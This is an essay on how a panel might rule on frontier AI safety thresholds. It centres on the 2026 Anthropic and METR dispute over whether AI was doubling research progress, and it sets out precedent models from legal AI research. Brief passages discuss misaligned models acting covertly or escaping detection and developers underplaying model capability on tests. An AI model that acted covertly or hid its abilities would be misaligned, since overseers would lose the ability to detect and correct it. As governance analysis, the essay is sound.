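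Under a standard, a developer has to guess what the regulator will require. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* analyses a regulator that sets its requirement only after companies have taken their first steps. The regulator can infer from those steps how expensive compliance is and choose a more suitable requirement, but companies that guessed wrong must pay to adjust. Standards therefore look better when adjustment is cheap. Filters on a model's answers are fairly easy to adjust, as Anthropic showed when it loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards, but improving security after someone has stolen a copy of the model does not get the copy back.

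A threshold can also specify when a developer should act but not what it should do. In one summary of its framework, OpenAI says that it must halt development if a model has Critical cyber abilities, until "Critical-standard safeguards exist", which leaves open what those safeguards are. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. By then OpenAI had isolated such models more strictly, encrypted saved copies, and introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. It had also paused a large training run and restarted it on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place. A developer in that position needs an answer during training, because a ruling in the week of release would come too late.

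A ruling before release solves part of the problem, because no developer would be punished for releasing a model in breach of a requirement that nobody had yet stated. In an ordinary lawsuit, a court may decide years later that a company should have behaved differently, whereas a licensing body decides before the company acts. Kaplow points out that the distinction between settling the law before and after the fact may then disappear, because the company already has a definite answer when it acts.

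The developer would still have paid for training and built its safeguards on a guess. Published reasons would help the next developer only if its model was similar enough. A panel could also answer questions in advance, such as what it would require if a planned model passed certain tests. This would give developers earlier notice, but the panel would be ruling on a forecast and might have to reconsider after seeing the real results.

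Clear notice can also make a rule easier to get around. Kaplow gives the example of tax evasion, where detailed rules can have this effect. If a developer knows that a score of 85% on a particular test will trigger expensive safeguards, it has a reason to stop trying to draw out the model's full ability once the score reaches 84%. A panel that looks at all the evidence is harder to game this way, but considering so much evidence also makes its decisions harder to predict.

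### How many disputed cases arise in a year

Public system cards allow a rough estimate of N. Anthropic summarises 12 release assessments between February and early October 2026, counting each pair of Fable and Mythos models as one. Most covered about three threshold questions, on known weapons, novel weapons and automated AI research. That makes roughly 36 determinations in eight months.

Most of these were routine. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same level of safeguards as Opus 4.6 after running automated tests and comparing the two models. It used only automated tests, without experts or volunteers, to check whether Claude Haiku 5.5 could help with known weapons, because the model was well behind Anthropic's strongest ones.

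Counting only cases where Anthropic itself expressed real doubt about whether a model had crossed one of its higher thresholds, three of the 36 determinations were contested. Two were the novel-weapons determinations for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. The third was about Opus 4.6's ability to do AI research. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule out the ability. Anthropic then surveyed 16 of its researchers and, despite their reassuring answers, chose to meet the requirements of the higher threshold.

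A broader count adds six cases, for a total of nine. Two are the novel-weapons determinations for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which performed about as well as the Mythos models whose status was in doubt. The other four are the known-weapons determinations for Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, where Anthropic described its approach as conservative. Three to nine cases in eight months is equivalent to about 5 to 14 contested determinations a year at Anthropic.

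Estimating the total for the whole industry requires more guesswork. METR lists twelve companies with published safety policies, but many of them release advanced models less often than Anthropic. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had as many contested determinations as Anthropic, and the other nine companies had none, the total would be about 14 to 40 a year. The true figure could easily be half or double that, because another reader might classify several of the Anthropic cases differently and the numbers for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are assumed.

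Relying on developers' own doubts probably makes the estimate too low. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI judged its o3 model to be below the High threshold for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects that o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, and that OpenAI did not explain why this left the model below the threshold. A panel would have more cases to hear if it accepted complaints from outsiders or covered models that companies use internally and never release.

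The cases would also fall into separate subjects, since a ruling on cyberattacks is of little use in a biology case. If 14 to 40 cases a year were spread evenly over four subjects, each subject would get roughly 4 to 10. At that rate a panel would need between ten months and two years to make the 8 expensive rulings in the invented example. Precedents on known weapons might last that long, but those on novel weapons might not if Anthropic keeps rewording the threshold.

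Routine cases suit a rule much better. A company could give a new model the same safeguards as a stronger model it had already assessed. Even that rule would sometimes need an exception. Haiku 5.5 was weaker overall than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but it predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than both on one part of one test. Anthropic decided this did not change the outcome, because the model struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences.

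## What a ruling would contain: the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's AI research threshold

In 2026, Anthropic had more trouble with its threshold for automated AI research than with any question about a single routine model. In February the company determined that its best model had not crossed the threshold. Over the following months METR twice found fault with the company's reasoning, and by November Anthropic was telling investors that the threshold had been crossed, or very nearly. No adjudicator ruled on the dispute, but Anthropic and METR produced documents much like the papers in a series of court cases. Reading them that way makes it easier to see what a usable ruling would need.

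### Two ways to cross the threshold

Anthropic watches for AI that can do AI research because each model could then help build the next, and every other dangerous ability might arrive sooner than anyone had prepared for. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two situations. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. In the second, the rate of progress in its models' overall abilities doubles. Anthropic must "observe or expect" this doubling, and automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must be a plausible cause of a substantial part of it. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has sustained, over at least three generations of models, without much help from AI.

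Almost all the argument has been about the doubling, starting with what "double" meant. The February 2026 text referred to compressing two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either progress itself or the researchers' productivity. On 2 April Anthropic settled on progress itself and wrote that the new wording did not significantly change the substance of the policy.

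The two readings differ greatly, as Anthropic's own example helps to show. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two normal years then give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, achieving that gain in one year requires algorithms to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

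Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its investigation of Anthropic, extends the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, which limits how much extra labour helps. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that rate takes nine times the labour. Doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.4, and overall progress by only about 1.2.

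The choice of reading made a practical difference. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a claim that Anthropic's Mythos model had made staff four times as productive. The writer doubts that Mythos was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast. But if the claim was right, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on the productivity reading. On the reading Anthropic adopted, the same simple model gives a speedup of about 1.5, well short of 2. That reading is probably the better one, since the danger comes from how fast models improve. But Anthropic was still ruling on what its own threshold meant, and it recorded the ruling as a minor clarification.

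### From "not crossed" to "imminently"

The February determination on Claude Opus 4.6 applied an older threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to decide that the model fell short. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. A lawyer using the February decision as a precedent would first have to explain why a finding about entry-level researchers bears on a question about doubling.

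METR's outside review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, followed in May. It covered the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that rated the danger from automated research as very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to support it. The survey was small, its answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people judge such things badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, and its argument dealt with full automation, although AI could speed up research a great deal before replacing anyone. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

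In the August Risk Report, which covered models that existed on 15 July, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version, in which Anthropic sounded less sure, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Even in the public version, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said it was "less confident" than before that it was below the threshold.

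Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and on 2 November it amended its prospectus. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported a new risk factor warning that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration, based on its internal estimates and its expectations for future models. Three days later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus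 again, declaring the threshold met on the basis of its expectations.

### METR's estimate

On the same day as its review, METR also published a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the design. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

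The main measurement is the growth in Anthropic's combined benchmark score, its own version of Epoch AI's index. METR compared growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025 and got a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

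Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, though it thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the early acceleration in late 2025. On full substitution, METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but that researchers described "signs of life".

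### The parts of a ruling

A court judgment has distinct parts because later readers need to use each one separately. The 2026 documents contained some version of almost every part, but nobody was responsible for combining them.

| Part of a ruling | What existed in 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A written threshold | A text that stayed the same from February to November |
| Record | Risk Reports, system cards, METR's reviews | A closing date, and one version for all readers |
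| Standard of proof | "Plausible", for the cause of a doubling | A standard for the doubling itself |
| Findings of fact | Several estimates between 1.4 and 1.97 | A decision on which to accept |
| Interpretation | The April clarification of "double" | The meaning of "expect" and the choice of baseline |
| Outcome | A list of duties that follow a crossing | Someone other than Anthropic to declare one |
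| Reasons | Anthropic's public explanations | The evidence METR found most informative |
| Dissent | METR's reviews and Cotra's essay | An adjudicator obliged to answer them |
| Scope | METR's limit to well-specified tasks | The later models and companies covered |

METR published two versions of its May review because Anthropic was revising the report under review and METR wanted readers to have its opinion of the original. METR also accepted Anthropic's conclusion partly on evidence that appeared after Anthropic had reached it. Closing the record matters because a panel that mixes early and late evidence can be right about the model but leave no one able to tell whether the developer's decision was reasonable when it was made. A ruling could assess the model and the developer's decision separately, each on its own dated record.

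The record must also specify which models count. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement by AI, lists estimates of the speedup published within a few weeks. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September put it at 1.5 or more, a later card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7, and METR's figure was 1.9. Mowshowitz attributes the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 to the inclusion of recent, unreleased Anthropic models. An outsider working only from public models could argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and no general change of pace.

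Even within Anthropic, the measures conflicted. The August report described an internal system called Model 2, which, as Mowshowitz observes, scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the combined index, or about a month's progress. But on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. A panel would have to decide and state which measure better fits the words "aggregate capabilities", or the next developer could choose whichever helped its case. The panel could quickly set aside some other measures, such as lines of code. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

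### Evidence the public cannot see

The largest gap was in the reasons. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR writes that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its purpose was to withhold confidential material that might help competitors develop AI faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. It also published a table of what it had seen but could not describe. Bot Mutiny summarises this material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

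Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. Evidence that AI is speeding up research is largely information about how to speed it up, so publishing it could make the danger worse. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thinks they were worth accepting to get the report at all.

Redaction would make a ruling much less useful as precedent, though. Suppose a panel had relied on a redacted forecast to rule that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and OpenAI later presented a similar benchmark trend. Nobody outside the first hearing could say whether the forecast had been essential or had merely confirmed what Anthropic's benchmark trend already showed. OpenAI could not argue that its case was different, because it would not know which facts had decided the first one. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so a reader has to trust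 both its account of the evidence and its interpretation.

Courts have had to deal with secret evidence too. In some British cases involving intelligence, the judge hears part of the evidence in private, and a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate challenges it on behalf of the person who may not see it. In 2009 the House of Lords held that the government must still tell someone under a control order, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, enough about the allegations for that person to instruct the advocate effectively. A panel on AI could similarly have a cleared critic test the secret evidence, and its published ruling could state the type of evidence in each redacted item, which side it supported, and whether the outcome would have been the same without it.

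The judge in such a case also decides what stays secret, whereas Anthropic decided for itself. Anthropic had even wider powers over an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. An adjudicator could not accept terms like these, because the developer with the weakest case would have the most reason to use them.

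Some of the omitted material was hardly a trade secret. A rival would learn nothing about training models from reading that a speedup above 2 "seems plausible". A panel could let a developer remove numbers and methods but require the public version to express the same confidence as the private one.

It would also need power over what investigators look at. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and improving capabilities. Yet Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring three things for the public, including the allocation of computing power. In the same document, Anthropic promises outside evaluators the kind of access that internal risk teams have. METR also noted that its willingness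 to criticise redactions might affect its future access to companies.

### Words that decide close cases

The estimates are so close to 2 that small questions of meaning, such as which baseline to use, can determine the outcome. The policy calls for the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI, but METR's baseline runs to October 2025, when some researchers were already using AI heavily. If AI had sped up progress in that period by just 6%, the true ratio would be 1.9 × 1.06, or slightly over 2. But METR warns that the historical rate may have been unusually slow, and a faster baseline would lower the ratio.

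A ruling should also settle how much of the doubling AI must cause. If AI accounts for 80% of a speedup of 1.9, it contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have produced a ratio of 1.72. A developer might argue that AI alone must produce a full doubling, which would require an overall ratio of 2.25. The text weighs against this argument, since it requires only that the doubling be "substantially attributable" to automation, and 80% is surely substantial. But a ruling should reject the argument expressly so that later cases don't have to revisit it.

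The word "expect" is harder to interpret. Under the policy's text, Anthropic would have met the threshold if it had observed a ratio of 1.7 but expected 2.2 from a model still in training. The policy does not specify how far ahead the company should look or how sure it must be. A developer that looked two years ahead might predict a crossing from almost any rising trend, while one that looked only a month ahead would get little warning. A panel might settle on models already in training, because the developer has some data about them and can still change its plans for them. Declaring a crossing based on expectation also helps safety, because the duties start before a model has the ability.

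### How sure the panel must be

A standard of proof is how certain a decision-maker must be to find that something is true. It does not determine who bears the burden of proof. In most civil cases, an English or American court asks whether the claim is more likely than not to be true. In criminal cases, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Judges usually avoid giving that standard a number, but many people would put it above 90%.

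Anthropic's policy has no such standard for the doubling itself, which explains much of the dispute about the July models. Anthropic and METR had the same private estimate of just under 2, with the same uncertainty around it. Anthropic said publicly that it was below the threshold, which is correct if the best estimate decides the question. METR said a crossing was plausible, which is also correct, and Anthropic had privately used the same word.

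METR's later estimate allows a rough calculation of how much the standard matters. If we treat its confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a probability distribution around 1.9, the chance that the true ratio is 2 or more is about 40%. A confidence interval does not strictly mean this, and the interval leaves out doubts about the method. If AI alone had to account for the doubling, the chance would be about 20%.

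| Standard of proof | Chance needed to find a crossing | Ordinary reading (40%) | AI alone must double progress (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Over 90% | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Substantial possibility | Over 25% | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Developer must rule it out | Over 5% | Crossed | Crossed |

Changing the standard of proof has the same effect as moving the threshold. If the uncertainty stays proportional to the estimate, a developer that must rule out a doubling with 95% confidence fails once its best estimate reaches about 1.45, while a critic who must prove a doubling with 90% confidence needs an estimate of about 2.3. The first test would have required Anthropic to declare a crossing by August at the latest, and METR's evidence would have failed the second even in November. The compromise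 standard, "more likely than not", is the least stable choice here because adjusting the estimate by a few hundredths could reverse the result.

The costs of the two possible errors offer a way to choose. Let p be the chance that the model has crossed, M the harm from missing a real crossing, and F the harm from declaring a false one. Declaring a crossing is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

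p > F / (F + M)

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. This makes a false conviction ten times as bad as a false acquittal, so the formula requires 91% certainty (10/11) to convict. For AI research, missing a crossing is probably worse than a false alarm. If the chance of a crossing is 40%, a panel should declare one if missing it would be more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

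A false alarm under Anthropic's policy would impose a fairly small burden. The company would have to complete ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all its critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, improve its own attempts to defeat its safeguards, and publish the results with outside review. It had already launched the security projects by April, before any crossing. If the company missed a real crossing, it might lack these protections just as its models began to improve much faster. This difference in consequences favours a low standard of proof, such as a substantial possibility.

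The case for a higher standard depends on consequences outside the policy. A declaration might alarm investors or push rivals to hurry, and if a regulator later attached a pause to the threshold, a false alarm would do serious harm. If that happened, the panel should revisit the standard openly, because otherwise its members might keep the low standard in name while reading the evidence more leniently to avoid a pause.

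Anthropic applied a low standard to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when its policy required it to show that a model was below the line. Under the same approach, the July models would have crossed the research threshold. Under the current text, however, that threshold is met if "we determine" that it is. There may be good reasons to treat weapons and research differently, but under a system of precedent Anthropic would have had to give them.

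### Safety cases as submissions

A panel could not do all this work without help in the weeks before a release. In court, each side's written submissions narrow the dispute, and a safety case could do the same here. The developer would state its main claim, such as "our models have not doubled the rate of progress", and divide it into smaller claims with evidence for each. It would also list its assumptions.

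Part of the August Risk Report already has this shape. Anthropic argues that the risk from misaligned models is low in eight numbered claims, some with further claims beneath them, followed by a list of limitations. This structure let Mowshowitz answer it almost as opposing counsel would. Mowshowitz accepts, for instance, that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations would probably have come to light (Claim 3), but rejects the claim that harm would probably be contained if such misalignment had gone unnoticed (Claim 6), arguing that a company is unlikely to have dealt with a problem it failed to detect. Anthropic also concedes that several claims would fail if Claim 1, that its models are poor at acting covertly, were false. A panel with both documents could focus on Claim 1 and the claims in dispute.

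For the AI research threshold, the declared assumptions would include the baseline period, the models counted, and the belief that a point on the benchmark index represents the same amount of progress at any level. This last assumption is getting weaker because, as METR notes, Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models score near the top and further improvement hardly shows. The developer would state, for each assumption, what evidence would undermine it and how much the estimate would then change. For example, leaving out the recent internal models lowers the ratio from about 1.9 to about 1.7.

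Assumptions written down in this way also limit when a ruling applies. If the panel accepts that an index tracks progress and researchers later find that it does not, anyone can see which rulings need review without searching the old reasoning for premises that the developer never stated.

One weakness of the method is that a developer chooses how to divide up its own argument, so it may cover the questions it can answer and leave out an awkward one. METR's complaint in May was about such an omission. Anthropic had argued carefully about full automation but overlooked acceleration short of it. The critic must therefore be free to add claims in its submission as well as dispute the developer's.

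### Agreement, dissent and scope

METR's May review resembles a concurrence, an opinion in which a judge supports the outcome but for different reasons. Those reasons matter because later decisions follow them. If a panel had announced only that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold in May, the next developer could have cited the ruling as approval for relying on a survey of 16 employees. A panel that adopted METR's reasoning would have reached the same outcome but ruled that such a survey proves very little. Developers would then have known to bring larger samples, finer answer options and some evidence that did not depend on staff opinion.

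Cotra's essay is closer to a dissent. Cotra, who has not seen the unredacted assessment, concludes from Anthropic's policy and METR's public findings that the company has already crossed the threshold. Cotra argues that AI must by now be speeding up researchers' work about tenfold, since easy discoveries run out sooner when progress is faster, and notes that Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speedup of around twelvefold. A majority could reply that the estimate is very uncertain, as Cotra admits, and that people tend to misjudge their own productivity. Publishing both opinions would keep Cotra's argument available in case later evidence supported it.

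An adjudicator would also have to disclose interests that might affect its judgement. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it. METR reported this, and a colleague with no such conflict checked that person's work.

The last part of a ruling is its scope, which is easily lost in retelling. METR limited its estimate to well-specified tasks and warned that the link to broader ability is uncertain. Scripps News made a much broader claim in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A panel could guard against this by stating the scope in a sentence or two at the end of its decision. For the July models, it might rule that Anthropic must act as though it had crossed the threshold because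 it could not exclude a doubling. It could limit the ruling to models in existence on 15 July 2026, measured by an index that was then close to saturation. It could add that it had not decided whether the models could replace Anthropic's researchers, or whether the same evidence would be enough under another company's policy.

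## How an earlier ruling constrains the next one

If a panel had ruled on Anthropic's July models, it would soon have had to decide whether that ruling also settled the case of another model with slightly different results. Lawyers mostly handle such questions by argument and judgement. Since the 1980s, computer scientists and philosophers have tried to define exactly when an earlier decision binds a later court. A panel can use their definitions to work out what each ruling commits it to.

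### Cases as lists of factors

Much of this work goes back to HYPO, a program that Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley described in 1987. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* traces its influence. HYPO generated the arguments that good lawyers might make for each side of an American trade secrets case, without picking a winner. CATO, a later program by Vincent Aleven and Ashley, reduced each case to a list of factors that favour one side or the other. The owner of a secret has a stronger case if a rival bribed one of the owner's employees, and a weaker one if the information was available elsewhere.

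Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* sets out the moves that CATO allows. A lawyer can cite an earlier case that had the desired outcome if it shares at least one favourable factor with the new case. The opponent can reply with an earlier case that went the other way, or can distinguish the cited case by pointing to an unfavourable factor that only the new case has or a favourable factor that only the cited case has.

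Suppose a panel must decide whether a developer needs stronger safeguards because AI is speeding up its research. In this invented example, the panel recognises two factors for stronger safeguards (s1 and s2) and two against (o1 and o2):

- s1: progress is near twice the baseline
- s2: staff say the model replaces junior researchers
- o1: extra computing power may explain the gain
- o2: gains are confined to well-specified tasks

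The factors in Case 1 are s1, s2 and o1. The panel orders stronger safeguards because of s1, progress near twice the baseline. It considers s1 enough even though extra computing power may explain the gain (o1).

Suppose another developer's case has s1 and o1. A critic cites Case 1, and the developer answers that the staff in Case 1 also said that the model replaced junior researchers. CATO gives the critic a possible reply, because it groups its factors under more abstract ones. If the new developer's work logs show the model finishing tasks that used to go to junior staff, the critic can offer that fact in place of s2, since both belong under "the model does junior researchers' work". *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) explains that a factor can replace or cancel another only if the two share an abstract factor.

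These moves produce a good argument, but they don't determine whether the panel is free to side with the developer. The philosopher John Horty addressed that question in 2011 with two definitions, the result model and the reason model.

### The result model

Under the result model, a ruling binds only those later cases that are at least as strong for the same outcome. A new case is at least as strong if it has every factor that favoured the outcome in the old case, and no factor against the outcome that the old case lacked. Let X be the facts of the old case and Y the facts of the new one, with the subscripts S and O marking the factors for and against safeguards. A ruling for safeguards in X then forces safeguards in Y when

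X_S ⊆ Y_S and Y_O ⊆ X_O

where ⊆ means "is contained in". If the panel required safeguards in the weaker case, it can't refuse them in the stronger one. The reason the panel gave plays no part in the test.

The new case has s1 and o1 but not s2, so the grounds for safeguards are weaker than in Case 1. Case 1 therefore does not bind the panel, which may decide either way. If a developer had s1, s2 and no alternative explanation for its gains, the grounds for safeguards would be stronger than in Case 1, and the panel would have to order safeguards.

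### The reason model

Under the reason model, the panel's explanation also constrains later rulings. The model builds on the legal philosopher Grant Lamond's idea that a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, which later courts must accept as correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* illustrates this with a trustee who wrongly gives away trust property. A court rules that the recipient must return it, despite having accepted the gift in good faith. A later court cannot decide differently merely because the recipient acted in good faith, since the first court weighed that fact, but it can if the recipient has since used the property as security for a loan, which the first court never considered.

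Horty turned this into a test of consistency. When a panel decides for one side because of a reason R, it ranks R above every set of opposing factors present in the case. Any larger set of factors that favors the same side and includes R also ranks above those opposing sets. A later decision is permissible if adding it to the earlier rulings never ranks two sets of factors each above the other. An outcome is forced if every permissible decision has that outcome.

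In Case 1 the panel ranked s1 above o1. The new case also involves s1 and o1, and o1 is the only reason a panel could give for refusing safeguards. Refusing would rank o1 above s1 and contradict Case 1, so the panel must order safeguards.

In a case with s1, o1 and o2, the panel may refuse safeguards because the gains are confined to well-specified tasks (o2). No one weighed o2 in Case 1, so ranking it above s1 does not contradict that ruling. The panel may also follow Case 1 and order safeguards, but it cannot refuse them based on o1 alone.

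Prakken proves that a panel with consistent precedents can use a shortcut to check whether one of them decides a new case. For each precedent, the panel lists the factors in the earlier panel's reason that the new case lacks, and the factors against the earlier outcome that appear only in the new case. If both lists are empty for any precedent, the panel must reach the same outcome as in that precedent. For the result model, the panel treats all the factors that favoured the outcome in the old case as the earlier panel's reason.

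| New case | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| s1, s2, o1 | Safeguards forced | Safeguards forced |
| s1, o1 | Free, because s2 is missing | Safeguards forced |
| s2, o1 | Free, because s1 is missing | Free, because s1 is missing |
| s1, o1, o2 | Free, because s2 is missing and o2 is new | Free, because o2 is new |

### How quickly rulings settle a subject

With two factors on each side, there are nine combinations in which each side has at least one factor (three possible sets of factors for safeguards, times three against). Case 1 settles one of these combinations under the result model and two under the reason model.

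Suppose the panel now refuses safeguards in the case with s1, o1 and o2 (Case 2), because of o2. This distinction binds the panel, so if another developer has s1 and o2, the panel must refuse safeguards again, even if it regrets the distinction. In Case 3 all four factors are present, and the panel orders safeguards because of s2. It is free to do so because Case 2 did not involve s2. It could not have relied on s1 alone, because it had already ranked s1 below o2.

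| Rulings so far | Settled under the result model | Settled under the reason model |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Cases 1 and 2 | 2 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Cases 1, 2 and 3 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Under the reason model, three rulings settle everything, because the panel has now ranked all four factors: s2 above o2, o2 above s1, and s1 above o1. This speed matters because, by the earlier estimate, the panel hears only 4 to 10 cases a year on each subject. But if the panel gives a careless reason in its first case, it will also have settled cases it never thought about. The result model protects against this by making the reasons merely persuasive.

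Three well-chosen cases would not settle every question in a real subject. With five factors on each side there are 961 combinations, so a panel would struggle to check by hand that its rulings were consistent, but software could help. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) applied the theory to real data. A 2025 Utrecht doctoral thesis with the same main title covers the theory's use in logical software and tests of it on several datasets, including a study of COMPAS, a controversial tool for predicting whether offenders will commit further crimes.

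Contradictions are most likely when two panels work separately. For example, one company's panel might rank s1 above o1 by deciding Case 1, while another company's panel ranks o1 above s1 by refusing safeguards in a case with both. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) resolves conflicts between precedents by looking at when each court ruled and which court ranks higher. Company panels' rulings would have dates, but neither panel would outrank the other, so they would need to agree on a tie-breaker or share a higher panel.

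Where the precedents leave both outcomes open, the panel has to choose on other grounds. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes judges then turning to justice, policy or principle. For an AI panel, the obvious ground is how the harm of a missed danger compares with that of a false alarm. The panel can't derive that judgement from either model, but once made, it constrains later panels under both.

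### Reading an earlier ruling more narrowly

The reason model works only if later panels accept the reason the first panel gave. A panel that disliked Case 1 might say that the ruling depended on s1 and s2 together, since both were present. A case with s1 and o1 would then fall outside the ruling. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, calls this restrictive reinterpretation. The House of Lords used it to avoid an old doctrine that an employer was not liable when one employee injured another. It read the earlier cases as applying only to employees engaged in the same activity.

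Mullins proves that if courts may freely reread every precedent narrowly, the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model. In the example, rereading all three rulings as narrowly as possible would reduce the settled combinations from nine to four, and the panel's written reasons would have no binding force.

Lamond regards narrow rereading as a kind of distinguishing. Horty regards it as overruling, and Mullins largely agrees, though he calls it a constrained form because the facts and outcome of the old case still limit what the later court can say. Horty and Mullins have the better argument, because rereading Case 1 removes the ranking of s1 above o1, which other developers may have relied on, while distinguishing it because of o2 adds a ranking and leaves the old one in place. A panel that rereads a case narrowly should therefore have the power to overrule, and should say that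 it is using that power.

A ruling is harder to reread once its reason has been used again. Suppose the panel had followed Case 1 in a published ruling on a developer with only s1 and o1. No one could say that the second ruling depended on s1 and s2, because s2 was absent. Mullins thinks a court could still reread the first case alone, but that this would look opportunistic. An AI panel could prohibit it. A panel therefore has good reason to publish even a routine ruling that follows an earlier one. Under the reason model, such a ruling adds no new ranking, but it shows that the panel meant the reason it gave in the earlier ruling.

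### Scores and other graded facts

The factor "progress near twice the baseline" turns a number into a yes or no. HYPO could handle facts that come in degrees, such as how many outsiders the owner had told about the secret. Researchers call these dimensions. For each one, the model only has to specify which direction favours which side.

The result model extends easily to dimensions. A ruling binds any new case that is at least as strong for the same outcome on every relevant measure. Suppose the panel ordered stronger safeguards in a graded version of Case 1, where the progress ratio was 1.9, 75% of staff said the model replaced junior researchers, and extra computing power could explain 20% of the gain. If a later model has a ratio of 2.1, a staff figure of 80% and a computing share of 15%, the case for those safeguards is stronger on all three measures, so the panel must order them again.

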